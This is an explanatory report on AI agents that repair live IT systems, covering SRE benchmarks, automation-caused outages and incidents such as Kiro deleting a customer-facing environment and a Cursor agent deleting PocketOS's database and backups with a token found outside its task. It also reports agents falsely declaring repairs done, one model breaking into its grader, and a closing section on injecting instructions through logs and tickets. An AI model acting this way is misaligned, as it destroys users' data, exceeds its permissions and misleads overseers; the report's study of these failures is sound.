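SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon, all from 2026, let agents change running systems and then measure whether the service recovered. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services working.) R2Act mainly graded the agent's choice of plan, but in these three tests the agent also has to carry the plan out. They cover the kinds of smaller repairs that a failover also needs, such as undoing a release or correcting a setting, but not moving a whole service to another site.

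*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems. Each problem is a single incident, which may combine several faults. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and make a repair. A program then checks that the fault is gone and that the service is healthy. STRATUS, an agent built for this kind of work, did best when it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, repairing the system in 78.5% of runs. Claude Code with the same model reached 75.6%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 reached 63.7%. STRATUS with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached only 40.4%.

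These figures include repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the repair had to be correct, Claude Code had the highest success rate, 60.7%. The agents repaired 68% to 89% of the systems after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Wrong diagnoses could still lead to repairs because some standard remedies work whatever the cause, and because an agent sometimes noticed that the fault persisted and reconsidered its diagnosis.

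One SREGym problem resembles the ticket company's storage fault. Reads from a disk failed intermittently. In three runs, STRATUS and Claude Code attributed the failures to the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk. An agent that made this mistake at the ticket company might fail back to the faulty storage unit.

Incident-Arena, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, has 20 tasks on an online shop, a business-management program and a workplace chat system. The agent has an hour, and once it reports that it has finished, an outcome check measures errors and delays for three minutes under fresh traffic. A safety check then restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. A run passes only if it passes both checks.

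By the published counts, the service was healthy afterwards in 71% of the 3,000 runs, but only 38% of runs also passed the safety check. The best configuration's pass rate is 64.3% in the paper's abstract, but 60% and 65% in other parts of the paper. Each configuration had only 60 runs, so the difference between 60% and 65% is three runs. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs across all its reasoning settings, and its estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row was 41%.

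Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, test agents under sustained pressure. Their orchestrating software injects about sixty faults into an application over an hour, with around six active at a time, and removes each one after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes the agent gets the full alert history and 110 seconds in which to act. Nobody tells it that an incident has begun or which alerts belong together. Each run receives the score

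100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

where a, b and c are 1 if the agent grouped a fault's alerts correctly, located the fault and repaired it, and 0 if it did not. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, which none did.

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 had the best score, 41.3, but repaired only 1.7% of faults. It grouped the alerts of 77.5% of faults correctly and located 49.1%. No method repaired more than 2.4%. An agent that grouped the alerts of every fault correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3. A fixed table that assigns a scripted action to each kind of alert, with no language model, came second with 33.5. Keep-agent itself groups alerts by fixed rules and calls its model only once every two minutes.

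| | SREGym | Incident-Arena | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | One incident per run | One to three per run | About sixty per run, overlapping |
| Time | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes per fault |
| Success | Fault gone, service healthy | Service healthy, repair lasts, no side effects | Points for grouping, locating and repairing |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
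| Best result | 78.5% of runs | 64.3% of runs | 41.3 points out of 100 |

The three results can't be ranked because they come from different tasks and models, and their scores measure different things. Incident-Arena used the newest models but has a lower score than SREGym, probably because its checks are stricter. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose cheap models for SRE-Marathon, so stronger ones might do better.

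Kimi K2.5 repaired 40% of the incidents in SREGym but at most 2.3% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. The two benchmarks ran the model with different agents, but Tian and colleagues also tested one agent, ReAct, under lighter loads. It repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. Faults in the short runs stayed until the end, so the agent had more time to repair them, which probably explains part of the gap. The loss of a data centre has one cause but sets off hundreds of alerts, so it falls somewhere between a single fault and many.

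Scores for human engineers on the same tasks would make these results easier to judge. In DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs that Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

SRE-Marathon also measures intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that touch something outside the incident it is working on or break a safety rule. Keep-agent's risk was 1.4% with Kimi K2.5 and zero with GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct's was 22% and 35% respectively, and it reached 59% in another run with a different sequence of faults. A low figure doesn't mean the actions were useful. OpenSRE, an open-source agent, had a risk of zero with Kimi K2.5, but 28 of its 30 actions were on faults that it never repaired.

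Tian and colleagues measure service degradation by counting the customer requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. They express this as a percentage of the count in a run with the same faults and no agent. If 240 requests fail or are slow without an agent and 300 with one, service degradation is 125%, which means the agent left customers worse off than if it had done nothing.

The results ranged from 77% to 151%. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, including the fixed table at 111%, customers were worse off than with no action. The same agent could help with one model and harm with another. For example, Codex scored 86% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 132% with Kimi K2.5.

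Small differences from the no-action run are weak evidence that a method helped or harmed. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues built, made no changes to the system with either model but scored 93% and 99%, so a run can differ from the no-action run by 7 points without any action. Another method, OpsMem, scored 124% after only five actions in three runs. Either those five actions did a lot of damage or the measure varies by much more than 7 points, and it is hard to tell which with only one no-action recording for comparison. The method that scored 151% carried out 68 actions, almost half of them on services with no active fault, so real harm is more plausible there.

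### False completion

An agent can report success when the service is still broken or will soon break again. The ticket company would then tell its engineer that no more work was needed, and would learn about the problem from its customers.

Sometimes the agent clears the alert without fixing the fault. Suppose a program at the ticket company opens a database connection every minute and never closes it, and the database allows 300. After five hours, new orders fail and an alert goes off. Restarting the program closes all the connections and stops the alert, but five hours later orders fail again. A benchmark that checks only the alert would count the restart as a repair. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that just restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, without fixing the defect.

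Other repairs are lost on restart. Many programs and routers keep their current settings in memory and read a saved file when they start. If an agent changes only the setting in memory, the service recovers at once, but the old value returns at the next reboot. In 782 of the failed runs in Incident-Arena, the repair was in place when the agent reported success but did not last through a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. A failover could fail the same way if an agent entered a new route on a router without saving it.

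An agent may also report that it has repaired a fault when it hasn't. Fu and colleagues tested this with a version of one task in which a hidden program brought the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tried a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. The agents were overconfident rather than dishonest, and a minute of repeated tests would have exposed the fault. Because the task was impossible by design, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. In all 17 runs of the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly.

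The same mistake is common in Incident-Arena's tasks with more than one fault. In 595 runs of these tasks, the agents carried out only part of the reference solution. They declared 549 of these runs complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Even a correct repair can fail if the agent stops too soon or carries on too long. Across all tasks, agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 41% of these still failed. In about half of the failures, the service had not recovered, often because the fault had left damage such as duplicate records. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety condition, for instance by raising a connection limit correctly and later raising it too far.

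A backlog can make it hard for an agent to know when to stop. Suppose 1,000 payment confirmations have piled up at the ticket company, 200 more arrive every minute, and the repaired program handles 250 a minute. The queue shrinks by 50 a minute, so it takes 20 minutes to clear. After two minutes it still holds 900 confirmations, which looks like a fault. It is too early for the agent to declare success, but making another change may undo a working repair. The agent should check that the queue is shrinking and leave the program alone.

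Fu and colleagues found that 70% of runs passed when the agent changed nothing more after the full repair, compared with 53% when it made further changes. When the agent reported within two minutes, 72% of runs passed, compared with 19% when it took ten minutes or more. Slow reporting may not be the cause, because an agent may take longer in a run that is already going badly. Raising the models' reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

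A program separate from the agent can determine when the recovery is complete. The ticket company might require ten minutes of orders at a normal rate, a successful purchase from outside and one restart of each changed program. The agent must not be able to alter the checking program. Fu and colleagues left some of the instructions for submitting an answer out of an early version of Incident-Arena, and in that version Claude Opus 5 broke into the machine that graded its work instead of completing the task.

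### Repairing network configurations

A failover also depends on routers, and a wrong line in one router's configuration can cut off sites that were working. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) tested nine language models on 231 faulty configurations. The networks had 20 to 754 nodes, and configurations averaged 16,100 lines, of which the faults altered about 50. Each model received the configuration files, a map of the network and a list of what no longer worked, such as a router that could not reach a range of addresses. The model returned a diagnosis and a set of edits. Software then simulated where the edited network would send its traffic and compared this with the healthy original.

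The benchmark counts the broken properties that the edits fixed (F), the broken ones they left unfixed (U) and the working ones they broke (R). The fix score is F ÷ (F + U + R) and the regression rate is R ÷ (F + U + R). If a fault breaks 100 properties and a model's edits fix 80 but break 10 that were working, its fix score is 80 ÷ 110, or 73%, and its regression rate is 10 ÷ 110, or 9%.

GPT-5.2 had the best average fix score, 57.8%, with a regression rate of 8.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score, 44.2%, but broke less, with a regression rate of 3.5%. Fully correct repairs, which restore everything and break nothing, were rare. GPT-5.2 achieved them in 25.5% of scenarios and Claude 4.5 Opus in 24.3%, and no model did better than 25.5%. During a failover, an operator might well prefer Claude 4.5 Opus, because new damage at the standby site could leave the company with no working site.

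The test scenarios are harder to fix than a typical configuration mistake. Only 81 of them contain a single fault and the other 150 contain two to eight, so a model that solved all the single-fault scenarios and no others would have scored 35%. The models also could not test their edits before submitting them. Protogeros and colleagues recommend letting a model revise its edits using feedback from the checking software, and newer models working that way would probably do better.

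A simulation of the final state can't show what happens while routers are changing over. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives an example with OSPF, a protocol routers use to exchange greetings and routes. A common set of commands first silences every port on a router, then reactivates the one that leads to its neighbour. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working one the neighbour may miss a greeting during the brief silence and drop the connection. An agent that lost track of its progress and repeated this step during a failover could interrupt the traffic it had just moved.

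NetAgentBench runs an agent's commands a second time and checks whether the network still does what it should. Its formula scores only the settled state, so an interruption that ended by itself would not lower the score. The four agents that Twabi and colleagues tested could do basic tasks, but on expert-level ones they sometimes destroyed working parts of the configuration or repeated commands that had no effect.

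OperAID, a 2026 benchmark by de Castro and colleagues, is closer to the problem a phone company faces. According to Fu and colleagues, it checks agents' repairs on a live 5G core, the central systems of a mobile network. It has three tasks, and Fu and colleagues' comparison lists no check that a repair survives a restart or leaves the rest of the system unharmed. Three tasks are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time would pass all three in one attempt out of eight. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, recommends checking agents' actions against the live system, as OperAID does, but adds that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test installations.

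### Undo and retry

An agent that is often wrong can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to reverse. STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, can undo a failed repair and try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* calls the underlying rule a "transactional no-regression property" and compares it to a rollback. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. "No regression" means that the group must not leave the system worse than before.

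Suppose the ticket company's agent uses undo and retry when 30% of payments fail at the standby after the failover. The agent saves the current settings, shortens the time the shop waits for the bank and measures again. Now 45% fail, so it restores the saved settings. It then corrects a firewall rule and keeps that change because the failure rate drops to 1%. If it hadn't undone the first change, the shorter waiting time would have kept causing payments to fail even after the agent corrected the firewall rule.

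Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top result in SREGym, 78.5%, to this mechanism. In runs without added disturbances, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, and it repaired 62% of the systems it had misdiagnosed. However, four people worked on both SREGym and STRATUS, and STRATUS led Claude Code with the same model by only 3 points.

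That lead disappeared when Clark and colleagues added short, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system. STRATUS fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at about 76%. One possible reason is that undo and retry depends on measuring the system's health after each attempt. If an unrelated program restarts at that moment, the agent may reverse a correct repair. Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation, but such disturbances are common in real outages.

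Retrying also takes time. STRATUS took almost 13 minutes on average to repair a system in the quiet runs, counting each run that hit the time limit as 30 minutes. That would use most of the 15 minutes the ticket company has in total.

Some actions can't be undone. The company can't unsend a confirmation email, and it can refund a charged card but can't stop the customer from noticing the charge. Deleted data is gone unless a copy exists. A restart erases whatever the program held in memory, including evidence of the fault. Restoring an earlier copy of the database also destroys data. If the agent makes a copy, tries a repair for five minutes and then restores the copy, it deletes the 1,000 orders placed in the meantime.

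The agent should buy a test ticket twice, because a failover is easy to abort only until the standby accepts its first customer order. It should make the first purchase through a private address before redirecting any customers, when it can still cancel the failover by discarding one test order. It should make the second through the public website after redirecting them.

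## Outages that automation causes or prolongs

The agents in those benchmarks could damage only test systems. On live services, automation has caused or prolonged outages that lasted many hours, and some operators have explained in detail how. Two automatic processes can undo each other's work. One fault can disable both a service and the tools for repairing it. A recovery can overload the systems that still work, and a program can have permissions it doesn't need.

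Language models played no known part in the largest of these outages, and none of the published accounts describes one carrying out a disaster recovery. The older outages still matter to an operator considering such an agent, because the agent would work alongside the same kinds of automation on the same kinds of network.

### Conflicting automation: AWS, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, which gives them the addresses of load balancers, the machines that spread requests over many servers. The set of healthy load balancers changes constantly, so AWS automated the updates to the DNS records. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner monitored the load balancers' health and capacity and regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses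 to publish. Another program, the Enactor, published the plans. Three copies of the Enactor ran independently in three availability zones, so that updates would continue if one zone failed.

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, two of these copies (call them A and B) collided in the Northern Virginia region:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and began applying it to DynamoDB's DNS names one by one. It ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
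2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans. Enactor B took a much newer one and quickly applied it to every name.
3. Enactor B then started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At that moment Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had compared the plans' ages only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
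5. The clean-up deleted A's plan for being so old, although that plan was now in force. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main name.
6. The missing plan left the records in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

From 11:48 p.m., programs that used DynamoDB's main DNS name in the region could not open new connections to it. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 a.m. They had to restore the records manually because the automation could not repair the fault it had caused, and they finished by 2:25 a.m.

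Deleting old plans, retrying slow updates and running three Enactors in case a zone failed were each reasonable on their own. But a single Enactor would have had no other copy to conflict with, so the redundancy AWS added for reliability also made this outage possible.

AWS mentions no language model in its account of the outage. The Enactors were fixed programs doing routine maintenance of the DNS records, which includes removing failed hardware from them. The outage is therefore direct evidence of what a fixed script with these permissions can do.

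The collision happened only because Enactor A was unusually slow to make its change after its check. Agents are routinely slow, and GPT-5 took about six minutes per incident in NIKA. Suppose that during an outage, engineers and other programs change something relevant at random moments, every 30 minutes on average. If a script acts a tenth of a second after its check, the situation will have changed in about one of 18,000 attempts. If an agent acts six minutes after its check, the probability of a change is 1 − e^(−6/30), or 18%.

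At the ticket company, the agent might find at 09:10 that the storage has failed and order the failover at 09:16. If a technician had restored the storage and reopened the shop at 09:13, the failover would start from the 09:00 copy and lose every order placed since then, including three minutes of new ones. A better model wouldn't fix this unless it was also much faster. The program that carries out the failover has to check again that the storage is down when it makes the switch.

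### Common-mode failure: Facebook, October 2021

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables both a service and the means of recovering it. Facebook had one on 4 October 2021, when its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours.

Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a maintenance command that was supposed to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

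An automatic safety rule then made the outage complete. Facebook ran its DNS servers at many smaller locations. Any location that lost contact with the data centres was automatically marked unhealthy and stopped announcing its addresses to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one location has a problem, because users then reach another. When the backbone went down, every location lost contact and stopped announcing its addresses, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

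Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres either, because the normal route ran over the failed network. Their out-of-band network, a separate network for managing equipment in emergencies, was also down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had stopped working too, because they depended on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres.

Nearly all of this comes from Facebook, and BTW Media points out that the company's account is not an independent investigation. Outsiders have criticised the design more than the bug. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that an audit tool could be a single point of failure.

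No language model was involved. The recovery work that went wrong was the withdrawal of the routes, and a fixed rule did it.

Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes failing DNS as the first symptom that outsiders saw, and says that DNS was not itself the problem. In the AWS outage four years later, the DNS records were at fault. In both cases, a program outside the company could not have turned the service's name into a working address. Rewriting the DNS records was the right repair at AWS but would have achieved nothing at Facebook, where the backbone needed reconnecting. An agent that could observe the failure only from outside would have had to guess which repair was needed.

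**An agent cut off from its model.** Suppose the ticket company's agent runs at the primary data centre and uses a language model hosted by another company. Every step of an investigation then needs a DNS lookup, a working route out of the building, a valid login and a working model service. If the data centre's edge router fails, the agent loses its connection to the model and can't diagnose the fault.

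Suppose a company needs its agent four times a year, and the agent can't reach its model 0.1% of the time. If those interruptions are independent of the emergencies, the agent will be unavailable when needed about once in 250 years. If one emergency in four is a failure of the network the agent uses, it will be unavailable about once a year, even though the provider's advertised availability would still be 99.9%.

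If the company moved the agent to the standby site, the agent would survive a network failure at the primary site. But it could no longer read the telemetry there or block new orders, so it would depend on the lease to stop the old database. Running a smaller model on the company's own hardware removes the dependence on the outside provider but reduces accuracy. In Cloud-OpsBench, the small model Qwen3-14B identified the right fault far less often than GPT-5. In either case, the company should send heartbeats from the agent to an independent monitor, because an agent that has lost its connection sends no alerts, just like one that has found nothing wrong.

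Cloud customers can have the same problem with their provider's controls. During the DynamoDB outage, many AWS customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their systems until 1:25 a.m., or open or update support cases until 2:40 a.m. AWS's support centre had failed over to another region as designed, but a program that looks up account details was returning invalid answers. The centre could bypass that program only when a lookup failed, so the invalid answers caused it to turn away legitimate customers. AWS's engineers also had to repair key internal tools, at about 1:15 a.m., before they could continue the recovery.

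Customers who already kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies throughout the outage, though the copies lagged behind. A recovery plan that required starting new servers in Northern Virginia would have worked poorly for most of the following day.

### Metastable failure: recovery that overloads the survivors

AWS had repaired the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but its services did not fully recover until 2:20 p.m., so more than four-fifths of the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage came after the repair. GitHub's 2018 outage also lasted far longer than the original fault, but that was because GitHub had to reconcile conflicting data. AWS had what engineers call a metastable failure, in which a brief fault or surge overloads a system and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the cause has gone.

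Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. (This Huang is not the lead researcher of *Gray Failure*.) They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, counting one case from inside Twitter and at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. The longest, at IBM in June 2021, lasted more than three days. Many of the reports lacked detail, so the team had to use judgement in classifying them. All the dated cases fall between 2011 and 2021, before operators had language-model agents.

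Suppose the ticket company has grown and now serves customers from two sites, North and South. Each can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 600. When a customer presses a button, the app sends a request and waits ten seconds for an answer. If none arrives, it sends the request again, giving up after three attempts. The servers process requests in order of arrival, including those the app has stopped waiting for.

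North fails, and an agent redirects its customers to South, which now receives 1,200 requests a second.

- For the first 50 seconds, South's queue grows by 200 requests a second. It reaches 10,000, which is ten seconds of work.
- From then on every answer arrives after the app has stopped waiting for it, so the apps send their requests again. Within another half-minute each customer is causing three requests, and South receives 3,600 a second.
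- After ten minutes a technician repairs North, and the agent sends its customers back. South again has 600 customers a second, exactly as before the fault. But each still causes three requests, because South's queue is still far too long. South receives 1,800 requests a second and can answer 1,000.

South will now stay overloaded at the same demand it handled comfortably an hour earlier. Its servers produce 1,000 answers a second, but almost all go to apps that are no longer waiting. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) finds the same effect in a single server, whose useful work stays near zero long after the surge has ended.

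A site in this state recovers unaided only if

new demand × attempts per customer < capacity

If each request is attempted three times, demand would have to fall below 333 requests a second, a third of capacity, for the site to recover. When demand is between 33% and 100% of capacity, the site can run well for years and still remain overloaded after a one-minute disruption. Operators run their systems in that range because leaving two-thirds of the hardware idle is expensive.

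The agent could have predicted the overload before it moved anybody. If one of n equally loaded sites fails, the load on each survivor is

old load × n ÷ (n − 1)

If one of two sites running at 60% of capacity fails and all its traffic moves to the other, the remaining site's load rises to 120%. With three sites at 60%, the two remaining sites would each run at 90%. The company could have sent South only 300 of North's 600 customers and shown the rest an apology. That would have kept South at 90% and turned away a quarter of all customers, whereas redirecting everyone lost nearly all of them.

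Once South is stuck, the obvious remedies can fail or make things worse. An agent that sees slow answers at South might move its customers to North, which would then receive 1,200 requests a second. Restarting South empties the queue, but if North is still down, the queue is back at 10,000 within 50 seconds. Turning away half the customers without a restart lowers the load to 900 requests a second, but after ten minutes the queue holds about 1.4 million requests, and with only 100 a second to spare, South would need almost four hours to clear it. The company has to limit incoming requests and then empty the queue. Huang and colleagues found that operators cut load directly in over 55% of the cases they studied, and some also restarted machines to clear queues.

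Restarts and failovers can also start the overload. Many services keep recent answers in a cache, a fast store that saves the database from looking them up again. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000. If the cache restarts, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity. A standby site that normally serves no users has the same problem when it takes over, because its cache is empty.

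Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom and that the fault is a loop of components, each of which disturbs the next by trying to stabilise itself. They simulated a server that could answer 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones, with every unanswered request sent again after four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one its backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. They call cutting load a suboptimal remedy, because progressively longer gaps between retries would eliminate the failure, and letting the server take new requests before retries would do so without the added delay. This advice is more useful to someone designing a system than to an engineer or agent handling an outage, who has to work with the retry rules already in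 place.

**The rest of the AWS outage.** The physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, each need a lease from a manager program before they can start a new machine. Renewing a lease depends on DynamoDB, so leases slowly expired while DynamoDB was down. When it came back at 2:25 a.m., the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. After several other attempts, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected managers, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

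New machines could then start, but the program that gives them their network settings also had a backlog, and some machines ran without a working connection until 10:36 a.m. Health checks on one of AWS's load-balancing services tested new machines that had no connection yet, wrongly removed load balancers from service, and put them back when the next test succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, which slowed down and triggered automatic failovers away from whole zones, taking healthy capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the automatic failover off, and the connection errors stopped.

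AWS's account of these hours does not mention a language model either. Both the lease renewals and the failovers were recovery work, and fixed programs carried them out as written. AWS has since said it will cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way.

An agent in the same position might be at a disadvantage because of its training and testing. The paper that introduced the idea of metastable failure, which Brooker (2021) quotes, treats the feedback loop as the root cause and the event that started it as only a trigger. Most diagnostic benchmarks inject one fault and reward the agent for naming it. An agent used to that task might correctly report that North's failure started the trouble, find that North is healthy again, and close the incident while South is still not answering any requests.

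Agents could also add to the load. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by researchers at Amazon, notes that control-plane services, which start machines and change settings, are often central to major outages of this type. Recovery agents call these same services. If a thousand companies in one region ran agents built on the same model, many might reach the same conclusion within a few minutes and request new servers in the neighbouring region. Each request would be reasonable, but together they could overload that region. Fixed scripts can cause the same rush, but their owners have chosen different timeouts, so the requests are less likely to coincide.

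### Excessive permissions: Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In the cases so far, the automation needed its permissions to do its job. Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use, instead had the same permissions as the engineers, because AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, in which four people said that AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

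Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It called AI's involvement a coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

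Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the newspaper's sources do not deny that the permissions were too broad, but they disagree about what to call the cause. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. But permissions only limit how much damage is possible, and how likely it is depends on who or what uses them. A fixed script with the same permissions could have deleted the environment too, but only if someone had written a deletion into it or pointed it at the wrong target. Nobody appears to have asked Kiro for a deletion. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal remedy on a test system, so a model trained on engineers' work would be likely to propose it.

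Neither side has said whether Kiro was repairing a fault, so this may not have been recovery work. The Financial Times reported a second incident that sounds closer to recovery work. A senior AWS employee told the paper that engineers had let an AI agent, Amazon Q Developer, "resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon says the claim that this second incident affected AWS is entirely false, and the account is weak evidence without more detail.

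### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms, kept its database with a cloud host called Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the database and its backups with one command. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deleting live data. The volume held the live database,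 and Railway stored the backups in the same volume.

Railway's version is mostly the same. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but when a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Crane claims Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but concedes that the token creation process made the broadest token the easiest to get.

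Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails while customers waited at the counter. He published his account before anyone knew whether the rest of the data could be recovered. Both companies have confirmed to 6abc that Railway recovered it, so the lasting loss was much smaller than the first reports implied. But for more than 30 hours, PocketOS had only the old backup to work from.

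This incident involved a language model, which was attempting a small repair that nobody had asked for, not disaster recovery. A fixed script with the same token could have deleted the volume just as fast, and Abdelwahab says that Railway's system gave the agent "the same answer a CI job would have", meaning an automated script that tests and installs software. But a script written to manage web addresses contains no instruction to delete a volume, and a script that met a login error in staging would normally have stopped with an error message instead of searching other files for a token that worked.

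The agent's written instructions told it not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is accurate. The command itself is much better evidence, and it shows that the written rule did not stop the deletion.

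PocketOS also had a common-mode failure, because one command deleted both the data and the first means of restoring it. The ticket company's standby would not protect against the same accident, because it is updated every five minutes and the next update would copy the deletion. The company also needs older copies that the agent can't access with its credentials.

### Amazon's retail outages, early 2026

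An AI tool can contribute to an outage even if it has no permission to change a system. In early March 2026, Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in one week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC also saw the original wording.

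Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents involved AWS or code written by AI. Amazon also denies that AI caused that one incident. It blames its systems for letting an engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline of Roytburg's article, which attributes the crashes to the bad advice. Amazon has not said which incident the advice contributed to, so nobody outside the company can connect it with the six-hour outage. Amazon's denial is also narrower than it looks, because it covers outages within a single week, while the deleted line referred to a pattern over several months. In addition, a change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any code written by AI.

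The tool was presumably based on a language model, since it drew conclusions from the text of a wiki. Amazon has not said whether the engineer was repairing something at the time. A fixed script could not have given the advice, but a script based on the same outdated page would have contained the same error, and an engineer who had read the page might have made the same mistake.

The ticket company could limit its agent to reading telemetry and still end up with split brain. Suppose the agent finds last year's runbook, which tells the engineer to open the standby for orders before blocking them at the primary site. She has been awake for ten minutes and the steps look familiar, so she types them in, and both sites accept orders at the same time.

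## Attacks through logs, alerts and tickets

The outdated runbook in the last example was an honest mistake, but outsiders can also mislead an agent on purpose, because they write some of the text it reads. Suppose a visitor requests a nonexistent page from the ticket company's website. The web server logs an error, normally with the requested address and a description of the visitor's browser. The visitor's computer supplies both, so the visitor can replace either one with a sentence. The visitor can also type a sentence as the username in a failed login, since the log often keeps whatever was entered. If an agent reads that log during an incident, the model receives the visitor's sentence along with the genuine error messages.

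A visitor can do this without a password or access to the log itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on controls for long-running agents, describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". The visitor controls only parts of the telemetry, and can't alter the time of an entry or the temperature of a disk. Tickets and chat messages are more exposed because their writers control all of the text.

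### Instructions and false evidence

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in data a language model will later read. In the simplest version, the attacker plants a log entry with an instruction to ignore the task and do something else. The model receives the operator's instructions and the log as one stretch of text, so it must infer which parts to treat as instructions. Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and companies sell filters meant to detect them.

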